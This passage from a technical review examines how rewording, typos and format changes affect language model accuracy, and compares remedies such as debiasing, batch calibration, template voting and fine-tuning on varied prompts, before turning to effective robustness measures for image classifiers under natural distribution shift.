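Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of rigid scoring. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three small commercial models, such as GPT-4.1-mini. For the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o wrote 12 prompt templates that vary the instruction, the option labels and the way the prompt asks for an answer. The researchers scored most answers twice, once with a rigid method (option probabilities or an extraction rule) and once with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

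Under rigid scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of half a point across templates. The standard deviations for all seven models were between about 0.4 and 1.1 points with this judge, which for 12 templates means a gap of roughly one to four points between the highest and lowest accuracy.

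The rankings also became more stable with the judge. With rigid scoring, switching from lettered to numbered options reversed the order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge. Their average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with rigid scoring to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the rankings were still somewhat unstable on the hardest questions.

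A good scoring script can work as well as a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the script simplified mathematical expressions before comparing them, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either the script or the judge.

*Brittlebench* uses a rule-based script to extract answers, and some of its figures suggest that the script missed correct ones. With worked examples in the prompt, adding quotation marks at both ends reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would score around 20% to 25%, so in many cases the model probably gave no answer the script could read. On unaltered GSM8K problems, *Brittlebench* reports 65% accuracy for Qwen3 32B, while Faghih and colleagues report 94%. This 29-point gap between set-ups is larger than almost any loss in the table.

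Opus 4.5 shows a similar discrepancy. Its accuracy on clean prompts was 78.6% in the main results but 92.0% in a separate analysis that left out every question for which the script failed to find an answer. Typos, deleted function words and runs of spaces lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.1 points in the main results but only 2.8 in the separate analysis. The two may also weight the benchmarks differently, so the excluded questions may not explain the whole gap.

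A formatting error, such as a missing answer tag, is a real failure when software reads the model's output, but it isn't evidence that the model got the question wrong.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

Apart from scoring, *Brittlebench* and Hua and colleagues mostly tested different kinds of prompt changes. Hua and colleagues used 12 templates that left the question itself unchanged, while the word-level changes in *Brittlebench* damaged the question's text. When *Brittlebench* only paraphrased, most models lost about a point or less, which fits the small variation Hua and colleagues found.

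Both papers also rely heavily on averages, which can stay the same while many answers change. To validate the model judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions for each benchmark, under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions overall, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template, which they present as evidence that templates matter little. On the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

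Gemma 2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge, as scored by the judge, barely varied across rewordings. Yet its answers to 7 of the 50 ARC questions that people checked changed between right and wrong. On GPQA Diamond, 24 of 50 did, so only 52% of the questions had a constant result. With so few questions, that figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way. A model can also have a constant result on most questions because it consistently gets them wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-4.1-mini had a constant result on 88% of the questions, but Faghih and colleagues found that it answers only about 16% of them correctly.

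Faghih and colleagues measured these changes more thoroughly, with 13 models and four benchmarks. They used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase the questions and automatic filters to remove paraphrases that were nearly identical to the original or seemed to ask something else. They then marked each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared the mark for the original wording with the most common mark across the paraphrases.

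GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% by majority vote across the paraphrases. The majority vote gave a different mark from the original wording on 16.5% of the questions, but the gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out. On 30.8% of the questions, the paraphrases did not all get the same mark. Across all models and benchmarks, up to 23% of questions got a different mark, while average accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 5 points.

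Faulty paraphrases could explain some of this. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that both versions meant the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. On GSM8K, all 13 models, from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on average. If a few per cent of the paraphrases had changed the problem, one would expect a uniform loss like this. Faulty paraphrases affect a majority vote less, and GPT-4.1 lost only 0.4 points by that measure. However, the researchers report that stricter checking did not change their conclusions.

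The stable averages are reassuring for someone choosing between two models, but the changes in individual answers matter more to someone who asks a question only once. If the question is hard, a different wording might well have produced a different answer.

### Medicine and business

The medical evidence from 2026 is limited. Kostić and colleagues included a clinical benchmark, AMEGA, in which a model writes free-form answers about 20 patient cases and another model scores them out of 50 against medical guidelines. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the 23 models' scores by 1.25 points on average, and changing the sentence structure lowered them by 0.54. With synonyms, GPT-5-mini lost 2.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 0.1. These losses are small, but a one-point drop could still mean that a model omitted an important test. Alkaeed reports that rewording altered models' medical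 advice, but tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and BioBERT.

Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, tested 11 models on office tasks such as summarising support cases and answering questions from company documents. To compute their score, they multiply the share of altered prompts that change the content of the output by the share of those changes that also affect a quality rating, then subtract the result from 1. For GPT-5.2, 14% of the outputs changed in content and the quality rating changed in 63% of those cases, giving a score of 91 out of 100. The score doesn't measure accuracy, and an improvement in quality lowers it as much as a decline does.

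The researchers also ran each model twice on identical prompts, and the average score was only 94.3. The other scores are only meaningful when compared with this baseline.

| Change to the prompt | Average of 11 models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical prompt) | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone or paraphrase | 85.5 | 90.7 |
| Requested output format | 84.0 | 91.3 |
| Input in one language, output in another | 82.1 | 90.6 |
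| Whole task in another language | 79.2 | 89.1 |
| Order of the parts of the prompt | 76.3 | 91.2 |

For GPT-5.2, ordinary rewording added only 2.6 points to the variation that already existed. The weaker models had more specific problems. Gemma 3 12B, for example, failed completely to produce valid XML, a common data format. All the base data came from synthetic IT problems, so the results may not apply to legal or financial work.

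### Do larger models and more reasoning help?

Within a family of models, the larger ones usually lose fewer points when a prompt contains typos or changed words. In *Brittlebench*, word-level changes lowered Qwen3's score by 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters, 8.5 at 8 billion and 7.5 at 32 billion. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found the same tendency in French, where heavy typos lowered six models' scores by 0.9 to 4.0 points. The pattern does not hold across families. In the study by Bogavelli and colleagues, larger GPT-5 models scored better than smaller ones, but of two models with 8 billion parameters, Ministral 3 came third overall and Llama 3.1 came last.

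Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models can even be less robust, because the loss from synonyms on MMLU grew with model size (a correlation of 0.84). This is partly because the smallest models scored too close to chance to lose much. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on these four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, and lost 0.9 points. The pattern did not hold among more capable models. Qwen3 4B fell by 9.7 points from 66.0%, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell by 9.4 points from 85.5%. The 4B model lost 24% of its accuracy above the guessing level, and the 235B model lost 16%. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost less even in absolute terms.

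Reasoning has helped little so far. *Brittlebench* compared Opus 4.5 with and without chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Chain of thought reduced the loss caused by typos, deleted function words and runs of spaces from 2.79 to 2.38 points. A judge model also rated the written reasoning slightly worse when the prompt was damaged.

In another test, typos lowered GPT-5.4's score more when it used reasoning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, mistyped one letter in 10% of the words of four benchmarks, including GSM8K. The model's score fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. Swapping two neighbouring letters instead lowered the score by 5.0 points without reasoning and 8.7 points with it. Filler words such as "um", which the researchers tested on open models,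 made almost no difference.

These losses are surprisingly large, given that Opus 4.5 lost only 4.3 points in *Brittlebench* when about half of the words had typos. Damaged numbers may explain part of the difference. *Brittlebench* kept typos out of mathematical expressions, whereas Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K. A typo that turns 15 into 16 changes the correct answer. Damaged numbers can't explain all of the difference, though, because the other three benchmarks involve little arithmetic.

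*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also found that reasoning had no consistent effect. It tested models that take in images and score how well a recorded sequence of actions fulfils a written instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more stable under paraphrase and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less stable.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are newer than the models in *Brittlebench* but are no longer the newest. There seem to be no published tests yet of how rewording affects the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. *AlienBench* (2026) tested both on six wordings of one creative prompt, which asked for a creature from another planet, and scored how far the creature departed from familiar ones. Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. However, the task has no correct answer, and each new wording produced only ten responses per model.

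### When the correct answer changes too

All of these tests keep the correct answer fixed, so a model that has memorised a benchmark could pass them. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) addresses this by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which a script can replace the names and numbers. If a shop sells 12 kettles on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, it sells 36 in total, and changing the 12 to 15 changes the answer to 45. According to Kostić and colleagues' summary of the results, models were strongly sensitive to such changes, especially to new numbers.

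The best-known figure from GSM-Symbolic, a loss of accuracy of up to 65%, comes from a different experiment. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes that the GSM-Symbolic researchers added a single irrelevant clause to each problem, such as a remark that five of the kettles were red. The clause leaves the correct answer unchanged, so this is a distractor test and gives little evidence about memorised answers.

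The 2026 paper reused the same 100 problems. This time, distracting context caused a collapse only for GPT-4o-mini, one of the older models. The models had more trouble with questions that had an impossible premise, such as a shop selling 12 of its 10 kettles, and often failed to point out the contradiction.

MATH-Perturb (2025) makes harder edits to competition problems. In one of its two versions, the original method no longer works, so a model that has memorized that method will get the answer wrong. A drop in score on this version is difficult to interpret, because a problem that needs a new method may simply be harder. Separating memorization from difficulty would require knowing how much the same edits lower the scores of people who had never seen the originals.

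## Why do harmless changes alter the answer, and what reduces the effect?

An edit that a reader barely notices can change the tokens a language model receives. "Kettle" may be a single token, but a tokeniser will probably split the misspelling "kettel" into pieces such as "ket" and "tel", which seldom occurred together in training.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured how far small prompt edits moved the hidden states of 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. A hidden state is the list of numbers from which a model predicts the next token. They made one to three edits per prompt, which were keyboard typos, surface errors such as a missing space or a stray comma, or synonyms chosen by GPT-5.4. Typos usually moved the hidden state furthest and synonyms least, which fits the finding that typos generally reduce accuracy more.

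Liu and Chu attribute this order to tokenisation, since a typo breaks up a word while a synonym leaves most of the tokens in place. That is plausible, but a typo also removes some information about which word the writer meant. Splitting correctly spelt words into unusual pieces would separate the two effects, but they did not try this. They also compared replacing tokens in the template with reordering them. Their main text reports that reordering moved the hidden state more, but their appendix reports the opposite for every model, so the result is unusable.

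### Cues from the format

Replacing a space with a line break can change a model's answer, even though the words stay the same. In ordinary text, layout helps predict what comes next, so a model trained to predict text learns to use it. Some of what the model learns about layout is irrelevant to the task.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes a simple test for such biases by Zhao and colleagues (2021), who put "N/A" where the item should be and recorded which answer the model favoured. With nothing to classify, a model should favour none, but models favoured answers that appeared often or last in the worked examples, as well as common words. These biases contribute to the differences between formats.

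Liu and Chu tried to measure whether the template or the question affects a model's output more. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks and split the variance in the model's score for the next token between the two. The template accounted for more of the variance than the question in every model except the two smaller versions of GPT-2. But some of their templates end with "Answer:" and others stop right after the last option, where a line break is a natural continuation, so a model should give "B" a lower score there than after "Answer:". The result therefore overstates how much the template affects the choice between A and B.

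Some wordings leave more for the model to infer than others. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance was associated with lower variance. They attribute this to specialist terms and explicit instructions. Scores close to the maximum have little room to vary, which may explain part of the relationship.

### Do small differences grow inside the model?

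A model passes its hidden states through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Liu and Chu asked what happens on the way to the difference between two prompts with the same meaning. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the two hidden states at some layer and $\pi(y \mid h)$ the probability of the correct answer $y$. If the hidden states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the model as a straight line near $h_0$, gives

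$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx g \cdot (h_1 - h_0),$$

where the gradient $g$ is the rate at which the log probability changes with each number in $h_0$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the change to at most $\|g\|\,\|h_1 - h_0\|$. A model would be insensitive to the wording if either factor were close to zero.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the distance and the gradient still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, ResNet-101, which brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models do not cluster equivalent prompts and therefore cannot treat them alike.

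The comparison is unfair to the language models. For ResNet, Liu and Chu scaled all vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, whereas a distance of 70 is possible only without scaling. Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, which increases the distance between them even if they keep pointing in similar directions. A high upper limit also allows a large change in the answer but does not show that one occurs. The limits at all layers apply to the same final change, so a looser limit in the later layers does not make the output less stable.

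A second experiment, by Liu and Chu, gives better evidence. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5 4B, the log probabilities of the correct answer under the two prompts originally differed by 2.49 on average, roughly a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. The same happened in all 11 models. The experiment shows that differences present in early layers persist and affect the answer, although some reduction is inevitable because replacing the state just before the output would make the two results identical. Replacing the state is no use as a remedy, since it requires running the second prompt anyway.

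### Unstable combinations of words

Qin and colleagues measured interactions, the contributions that words make only in combination, in 50 open models. They used questions from ARC and MMLU and five templates that differed in details such as letter case. When a new template changed the answer, about half of the large interactions changed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept a similar value.

They also found that instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further on examples of instructions and responses, had more stable interactions than their base models, and that larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt also increased stability, with most of the benefit coming from the first example. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, were less stable than models that use all their parameters for every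 token. Qin and colleagues suggest that a new template may send the same question through different sub-networks.

All of these factors mainly stabilised interactions between a few words. Interactions between many words remained the least stable, which Qin and colleagues take to mean that models have trouble learning complex patterns reliably. A simpler explanation may be that interactions between more words combine more model outputs. An interaction between two words combines four outputs, and one between eight words combines 256. If each output varied independently by the same amount, the eight-word interaction would vary eight times as much as the two-word one.

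The method describes instability in more detail than accuracy does, but it does not explain its cause, because a set of interactions can reproduce the outputs of any model, stable or not.

### A systematic shift

Zhou and colleagues argue that the effects of random typos often don't cancel out on average inside a network. Many networks contain units that output $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. At $z = 0$ the output is 0. If noise moves $z$ to 1 or −1 equally often, the output is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average rises to 0.5 even though the noise averages zero.

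Let $M_i(x)$ be one output of a module, such as a layer or the final scores for the answers, and let $\delta$ be a random perturbation. Zhou and colleagues call the average change,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[M_i(x+\delta) - M_i(x)\big],$$

the perturbation-induced bias. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" when its score is above 0, and that a positive review scores 2 and a negative one −1. If typos raise both scores by 1.5 on average, the negative review ends up at 0.5 and the classifier gets it wrong. Subtracting 1.5 from every score fixes this. But if typos push the two scores towards each other, no constant correction will help.

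For $m$ inputs with $n$ components each, where noise changes each component by at most $c$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\phi$ no output moves by more than

$$\epsilon_i = C_i + c\,\gamma_i\sqrt{2n\ln(2m/\phi)}.$$

Here $C_i$ is the largest bias for any input, and $\gamma_i$ limits how fast the output can change with the input. Researchers often try to make networks robust by reducing $\gamma_i$, which shrinks only the second term. If $C_i$ is large, the guaranteed limit stays large.

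This seems to contradict the early results on images, where random noise did little harm because its effects mostly cancelled out over many pixels. Zhou and colleagues found that the features relevant to each of their language tasks varied mainly along four or five directions, which gives the effects much less opportunity to cancel out.

But a shift that is the same for every item cannot explain all of the sensitivity. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, attributes 54% of the variability in individual results to interactions between the wording and the item, meaning that different wordings help with different items. This share was above 70% on two of the test sets, one about entailment and one about word meanings.

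### Debiasing

Zhou and colleagues propose removing the bias by changing the module's output to $M_i(x) - b_i$. In the simplest version, $b_i$ is a constant, while the more flexible version uses a linear regression to predict it from the features of each input. The regression needs clean prompts and perturbed copies but no correct answers, and it adds almost no computation when the model runs. It also needs access to the model's weights.

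They tested base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B on nine classification tasks. On one task, format changes lowered Llama's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) by 20.9 points. A constant correction recovered 11.1 points but lowered balanced accuracy on clean prompts by 10.1. The input-dependent correction recovered 16.9 points and lowered it by 1.9. The table gives averages for the input-dependent correction. All columns except the third are percentages of each model's balanced accuracy on clean prompts.

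| Perturbation and model | Loss from the perturbation | Share of the loss recovered | Change on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format, Llama | 26.2 | 20.1 | −4.9 |
| Format, Olmo | 16.7 | 67.8 | −3.7 |
| Format, Qwen | 17.9 | 93.4 | −2.9 |
| Typos, markup and hidden characters, Llama | 21.3 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Typos, markup and hidden characters, Olmo | 26.9 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Typos, markup and hidden characters, Qwen | 2.8 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

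Whether debiasing is worthwhile depends on how common perturbed prompts are. On average, debiasing Qwen against format changes is worthwhile if more than about 15% of prompts have an unusual format, while debiasing Llama against typos is worthwhile only if more than about half of prompts contain them. The results also varied a lot between tasks, especially for Llama with format changes. The table covers only tasks on which perturbations had lowered the score by more than 1%, so the losses it shows are larger than one would normally expect.

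Debiasing a middle layer may work for open-ended answers too, though the evidence is preliminary. Text perturbations lowered Qwen's score on GSM8K by 34.3 points. Debiasing layer 8 recovered 69% of the loss, but debiasing layer 32 increased it by 80%.

#### A guarantee for random changes

The same theory gives a guarantee for individual items. If the margin, which is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival, is larger than the average shift plus an allowance for random variation, the model will answer correctly under at least 90% of random perturbations. Unlike a strict certificate, this guarantee allows up to one in ten perturbations to cause a wrong answer, so it offers little protection against someone who searches for them.

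Debiasing raised the share of items covered by the guarantee under format changes from 9% to 56% for Qwen and from 8% to 17% for Llama. Accuracy on the covered items was close to 100% when they were tested with perturbed prompts, so the guarantee is conservative. It depends on the kind of perturbation used to estimate the average shift, which may differ from the mistakes users make.

### Calibration

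Calibration also corrects a shift in the scores, but it leaves the model unchanged. In batch calibration, the tester runs a batch of inputs with the same template, computes the average log probability of each answer, and subtracts it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \Big(\log p(y \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{B}\textstyle\sum_{k=1}^{B} \log p(y \mid x_k)\Big).$$

A model might score four reviews 2, 1, −1 and −2, where each score is the log probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". A new template that favours "positive" raises the scores to 3.5, 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the model now labels the third review positive. The average score is now 1.5, and subtracting it from each score restores the original values.

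This works because half of the reviews were positive. If all four are positive, with values of 3, 2.5, 1.5 and 1, the average is 2 and calibration turns two correct answers into errors. The method needs only one run per input and no labels, but it needs a fixed set of possible answers and the probability of each.

### Combining several runs

Template averaging runs the same item under several templates and averages the probabilities of each answer, so using five templates requires five runs per item. A single bad template can change the result. If three templates give the correct one of two answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, the average is 0.42 and the wrong answer is chosen. A majority vote across the templates would choose the correct answer, and it also works with commercial models that return only text.

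Sensitivity-aware decoding runs the model on several altered copies of the input and penalises answers whose probability varies between them. It picks the answer with the highest value of

$$\alpha\,P(y \mid x) - (1-\alpha)\,s,$$

where $s$ is the variance and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. An answer with a slightly lower but steadier probability can therefore win. If there are only two possible answers and their probabilities add up to 1, both have the same variance and the penalty has no effect. This method also multiplies the number of runs.

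### Comparing the remedies

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared these remedies under the same conditions. They tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task they measured the spread in accuracy over 10 formats. The baseline was few-shot prompting with two worked examples in the same format as the item.

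Seleznyov and colleagues count five methods in the abstract of their August 2025 preprint but four in the version published that November. Besides the few-shot baseline, they test batch calibration, template averaging, sensitivity-aware decoding, fine-tuning on varied formats, and the same fine-tuning with a consistency term in the preprint. In its introduction, they treat fine-tuning on varied formats as a second baseline, which leaves four.

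| Remedy | Runs per input | Accuracy against few-shot prompting | Spread against few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | One | Higher on all 8 models | Lower on 6 of 8 |
| Template averaging | One per template | Lower | Lower on 4 of 8 |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | One, after training | Much higher | Lower on 1, higher on 1, no significant difference on 6 |

Fine-tuning on varied formats is the clearest case of a remedy that raises accuracy without making the model less sensitive. Sensitivity-aware decoding ranked last among the four main methods and the baseline, with an average rank of 4.3 on a measure that accounts for unequal class sizes.

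When they changed the tests so that 90% of the items in each task belonged to one class, every method did worse, and batch calibration declined most. Its average rank worsened from 2.6 to 3.2, behind ordinary few-shot prompting at 2.7. Fine-tuning still ranked first. Testing the fine-tuned models on new combinations of familiar format features made little difference. But when the training data came from a different source than the test tasks, fine-tuning reduced accuracy below the few-shot baseline, which shows that its advantage had come largely from training on data from the same source.

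The variation across formats also depended on how the answer was extracted. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, and about 16 points when the model wrote its answer and a script looked for an exact match. The other models showed the same tendency. Strict matching probably causes some of this instability, since Hua and colleagues got very stable results when a more flexible judge scored written answers.

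Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two of the leading models at the time, on 10 of the tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. GPT-4.1 was only slightly more accurate than Qwen on these tasks (62.4% against 60.5%), so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain its stability. On individual tasks, the spread for the two large models still reached 8 to 10 points. A majority vote over templates reduced the average spread to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy.

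### Training on varied prompts

Fine-tuning looks somewhat better in a second comparison. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four base models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from tasks not in the training data. Their prompt templates differed in wording and structure, and they scored outputs from 0 to 1 by overlap with the reference answer.

Training on many templates instead of one raised the score under the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama 3.2 1B, and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3 0.6B. These gains came from using a single template in each batch, the group of examples used to compute one update. With Llama 3.1 8B, several of the multi-template methods significantly lowered the score under the worst template. Under every method tested, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance. Some of that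 gap may come from scoring, because a correct answer in unexpected words overlaps less with the reference answer.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared their models with ones trained on a single template, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models and gave the baseline two worked examples. The clearest gains also came from the smallest models. Sadrieh and Štefánik fine-tuned the 8B models with LoRA, which reduces computation by training only a small set of added parameters, and Seleznyov and colleagues also used LoRA.

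#### Consistency training

Varied training data reward the model for giving the right answer under each template. Consistency training also rewards it for giving similar answers under different templates. The method that both studies tested, PPCL, minimises

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{original}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{paraphrase}} + \lambda_3 D,$$

where the first two terms are the usual training errors on the two versions of a prompt. The third, the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D$, measures how much the output probabilities differ between them and is zero if they are identical. Each example needs two passes through the model, but the finished model costs no more to run.

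The extra term brought little benefit in either study. For all their models, Seleznyov and colleagues got lower accuracy and a higher spread with it than with varied formats alone. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that varied templates alone reduced the divergence by a factor of two to five on familiar tasks. PPCL reduced it further for the Llama models, but this advantage disappeared on the unfamiliar test tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the weight $\lambda_3$ only on the two smallest models, so better settings might narrow the gap. The one exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where PPCL had the best average and worst-template results by a different measure of accuracy.

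They also tested CoIN, which trains the model to give equivalent prompts similar hidden states and to separate prompts that look alike but mean different things. This worked very well when the hidden states included the correct answer, as in training. The effect almost vanished at the end of the prompt, before the answer, which is where it would have to work to help a user.

#### Conflicting updates

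Training on different templates can change the same parameter in opposite directions. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, which comes from the same project, reports such conflicts for 57% of the trainable parameters. Suppose four templates produce changes of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5 to one parameter. Ordinary training would apply the average, 0.1. Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES drops very small changes, finds the sign shared by most templates, and averages only the changes with that sign, which gives 0.3 in this example. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

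According to the thesis, these methods nearly halved the variance in individual results with little loss of accuracy, but only when all of a model's parameters were trained. The other training methods raised average performance but did not reliably reduce that variance. These results come from only one project so far, and the method needs a separate gradient for each template.

### Rewriting the input first

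A developer can also try to remove the perturbation before it reaches the model, for example by using a spelling checker or a second language model to put the prompt into standard English. This adds a step for every input. If the rewriting is good, the main model receives the kind of text it handles best, which may be why GPT-4o's paraphrases helped two Llama models in *Brittlebench*.

A rewriting model can introduce errors, though. Kostić and colleagues used one that replaced the names of psychological theories, and a spelling checker could similarly replace an unusual product name. Zhou and colleagues mention a related method, self-denoising, which has improved accuracy in experiments but needs several runs per prompt. Neither Seleznyov and colleagues nor Sadrieh and Štefánik included input rewriting in their comparisons, so it is unclear how it compares with calibration or voting.

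Rewriting the template takes less computation per use than rewriting each input. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes two methods for doing this. COPLE replaces words in the instruction one at a time and keeps the versions that perform best on a set of trial tasks. BATprompt perturbs the inputs and has a language model revise the instruction until it works despite the changes. The developer has to repeat the search for every new task, and the model itself remains as sensitive as before.

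## How is robustness to natural shift separated from plain accuracy?

When a tester rewords a prompt, each new item can be compared with its original. Under natural shift, the two test sets contain different items, so the tester can compare only a model's accuracy on each set. Taori and colleagues use two made-up models to show why these accuracies are hard to interpret. The first scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%.

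The second model is the better choice for the shifted data, where it is one point more accurate. But its accuracy falls 14 points between the tests while the first model's falls only 5, so a researcher looking for training methods that make models robust would rather study the first. Ranking models by shifted accuracy doesn't show this difference. Ranking them by the size of the drop doesn't work well either, because more accurate models often have smaller drops anyway.

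### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues compare each model with ordinary models that do equally well on the standard test. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta(x)$ the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

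To find $\beta$, they plot many ordinary models and fit a straight line, after converting both accuracies to the logit scale, $\mathrm{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x)) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b.$$

On this scale, an improvement from 90% to 95% is about as large as one from 50% to 68%, and the line cannot predict an accuracy above 100%.

Suppose the slope $w$ is 1 and the intercept $b$ is −0.6. The logit of 80% is 1.386. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.786, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 68.7% on the shifted test. The first model scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +6.3 points. The line predicts 83.2% for the second model, which scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −7.2 points. The slope and intercept are invented, but the ranking depends little on them, because the first model has the higher effective robustness whenever ordinary models gain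 more than one point on the shifted test as their standard accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

On the same line, an ordinary model with 80% accuracy on the standard test loses 11.3 points under shift, and one with 90% loses 6.8. Ranking models by accuracy lost would therefore make the second look more robust, although both have an effective robustness of zero.

Effective robustness can also rise while a model gets worse. Imagine a training method that turns the second model into the first. Effective robustness rises by 13.5 points, but accuracy falls on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when an intervention turns $f$ into $f'$:

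$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Here $\tau$ is −1 point. It is also common for $\tau$ to be positive without any gain in $\rho$. If longer training moves an ordinary model along the line from 80% to 90%, $\tau$ is +14.5 points and $\rho$ stays at zero, so the model is more accurate under shift but no more robust than its standard accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues want an intervention to make both positive.

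On a test that scores each classifier on its worst frame in a short video clip, models trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarial training of the ResNet-50 network had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so a user would have been better off with the ordinary version.

### The trend among image classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They fitted the line only to the ordinary models, of which they describe 78. They also describe 86 models with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on much more data, so the three groups add up to 194 rather than 204.

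Seven of the conditions are natural shifts. Four use newly collected images or video frames, two use the worst frame from a video, and the last is ImageNet-A. When a shifted test covers only some of ImageNet's categories, standard accuracy is measured on only those categories. ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes, shares 113 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

On ImageNetV2, the ordinary models lay almost exactly on the line, with an $r^2$ (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of 1.00 after rounding. The $r^2$ was 0.95 on ObjectNet and 0.83 on the noisiest of the four newly collected sets. Most models with robustness interventions also lay close to the line, so their better scores on shifted images mostly reflected better scores on ordinary ones.

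Larger and more diverse training data were the main exception, though the gains were small on ImageNetV2. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. One of the best models, trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points where the line predicted 8.6, but another model trained on the same extra images had an effective robustness of −0.23. Extra data brought far larger gains, up to 29.1 points, on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

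The amount of data alone does not seem to explain this. When Taori and colleagues trained on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell on both tests and the models stayed on the line. Leaving out categories had the same effect. These experiments only made ImageNet smaller, so they don't rule out a benefit from much larger datasets.

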